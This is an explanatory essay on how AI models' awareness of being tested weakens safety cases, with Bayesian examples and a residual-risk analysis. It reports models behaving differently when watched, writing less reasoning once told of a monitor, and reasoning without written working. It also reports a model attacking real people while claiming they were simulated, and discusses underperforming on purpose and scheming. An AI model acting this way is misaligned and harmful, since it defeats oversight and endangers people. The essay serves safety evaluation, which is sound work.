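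Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases in one test.

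The finding weakens the inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use. To see by how much, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is untrustworthy, meaning that it misbehaves in one situation in ten when it does not suspect a test. The developer runs 100 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the model never suspects a test, an untrustworthy one would pass them all with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, and the developer can practically forget its doubt. Now suppose the model suspects a test 96 times out of 100 and always behaves well when it does. Only four tests reveal anything. An untrustworthy model would pass with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and by Bayes' theorem the chance that the model is untrustworthy falls only from 10% to

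(0.10 × 0.66) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.66) ≈ 6.8%.

The developer would need about 2,500 tests to get 100 informative ones.

Discarding all 96 tests is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and can believe it without acting differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which behaviour stays the same, and argues that Anthropic says little about it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did report that in 43% of its audit transcripts, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. If the developer in the example had to discard 43 tests instead of 96, its doubt would fall to about 0.03%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how often awareness changes behaviour, which the 96% figure does not measure.

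Some evidence suggests that AI models behave differently when they know they are being watched. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its AI agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once told that a monitor was present. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The candidate explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. Either could produce good test results, so the results alone give little reason to prefer one explanation.

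Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks it is being tested. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model's awareness of being tested therefore undermines the results that support a safety case's top claim much more than the results that count against it.

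Testers can make their tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as a research assistant at an AI company and studied whether the models could tell such scenarios from real use. UK AISI says models considered that they were being tested substantially less often in its simulation of a coding agent than with an existing tool. The 96% figure comes from a newer model, so a setting realistic enough for one model may not be realistic enough for the next.

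Reading the model's written reasoning is another possible remedy, since it may reveal whether the model suspects a test, but this only helps if the model writes its reasoning down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to hide. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties it depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

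Test awareness threatens DeepMind's second premise in two ways. A model that recognised tests and underperformed on purpose could fail both the stealth tests and the awareness tests, so the two doubts are not independent. Suppose that four percentage points of each 10% doubt come from this possibility. The doubt that Gemini lacks at least one capability is then

0.04 + (0.06 × 0.06) / 0.96 ≈ 4.4%,

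instead of 1%. Recognising a test is also a form of situational awareness in itself. It is only part of what DeepMind meant by the term, which included seeking out facts about the deployment and using them, and a result for Mythos 5.2 does not refute a claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning during an AISI test that the evaluator was reading its thoughts, and DeepMind has acknowledged that this model is harder to monitor than earlier versions. A new inability argument for it would probably have to depend much more on the tests of stealth.

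### Analysing the residual risk in steps

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI safety cases take their name from safety engineering but not enough of its method. Most such cases argue, after training, that tests revealed nothing dangerous. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want AI developers to record the hazards, reduce the risks at every stage from training data to retirement, and have a named risk owner accept whatever risk remains.

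Evidence from earlier stages of development would help, because a model that recognises a test cannot change how its developer chose the training data. But this evidence is also inductive, so a good training process does not guarantee a safe model, just as, in Habli's account, good processes do not guarantee reliable software.

Their example is the risk that a model helps somebody to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The analysis has these steps:

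1. *Find the source.* The capability comes from information in the training data. The developer cannot remove all of it, because there is too much data.
2. *Reduce the risk.* The developer trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, so that it learns to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly.
3. *Reduce what remains.* The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
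4. *Accept the rest.* The risk owner may accept that training on people's judgements makes the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

The order of the steps is sensible, and a reader can see what the developer tried and why it went further. But the last step accepts the risk of sycophancy, which is a side effect of the second step, when the analysis was supposed to be about weapons. The analysis doesn't estimate the risk that the model still helps somebody make a weapon after all three measures, set a limit for that risk, or decide whether to accept it. It would fail the standard the reviewers applied to DeepMind for the same reason.

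The example also leaves out the possibility that the two kinds of training could fail together. Both are meant to change how the model responds to a request, and a developer would probably check both with similar tests. If so, a request unlike any in the tests could defeat both, much as milky drugs defeated both of the pump's safeguards against air.

Feakins and colleagues do give figures for another hazard, scheming. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming, reported that deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%, and the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But estimating that risk also requires knowing how many tasks the model does and how much harm each occasion of scheming would do. If the true rate were 0.5% and the model did a million comparable tasks a day, it would scheme 5,000 times a day. The rate in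 use would be higher than in tests if the model behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

They note that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite, and suggest that the ALARP test eases this problem. The test does not seem to do so by itself, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm. Someone would first have to give the harm a finite value or set a limit on its probability.

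With such a limit, a developer can add the missing steps even if its estimates are very rough. Suppose it will accept at most one chance in 100,000 per year of severe harm, and is 95% confident in an inability argument like DeepMind's. If the argument is wrong, it can only guess that the yearly chance of severe harm is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. The risk from its doubt is then between

0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻³ per year.

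Even the lower figure is five times the limit, so the developer knows without a better estimate that it cannot accept the doubt. To meet the limit, it would need 99% confidence at the optimistic end of the range and 99.99% at the other, and tests that reviewers rate as weak evidence about deployment will not provide either. Limiting which systems the model can change would be a better use of the developer's time, because that reduces the harm whichever premise is false.
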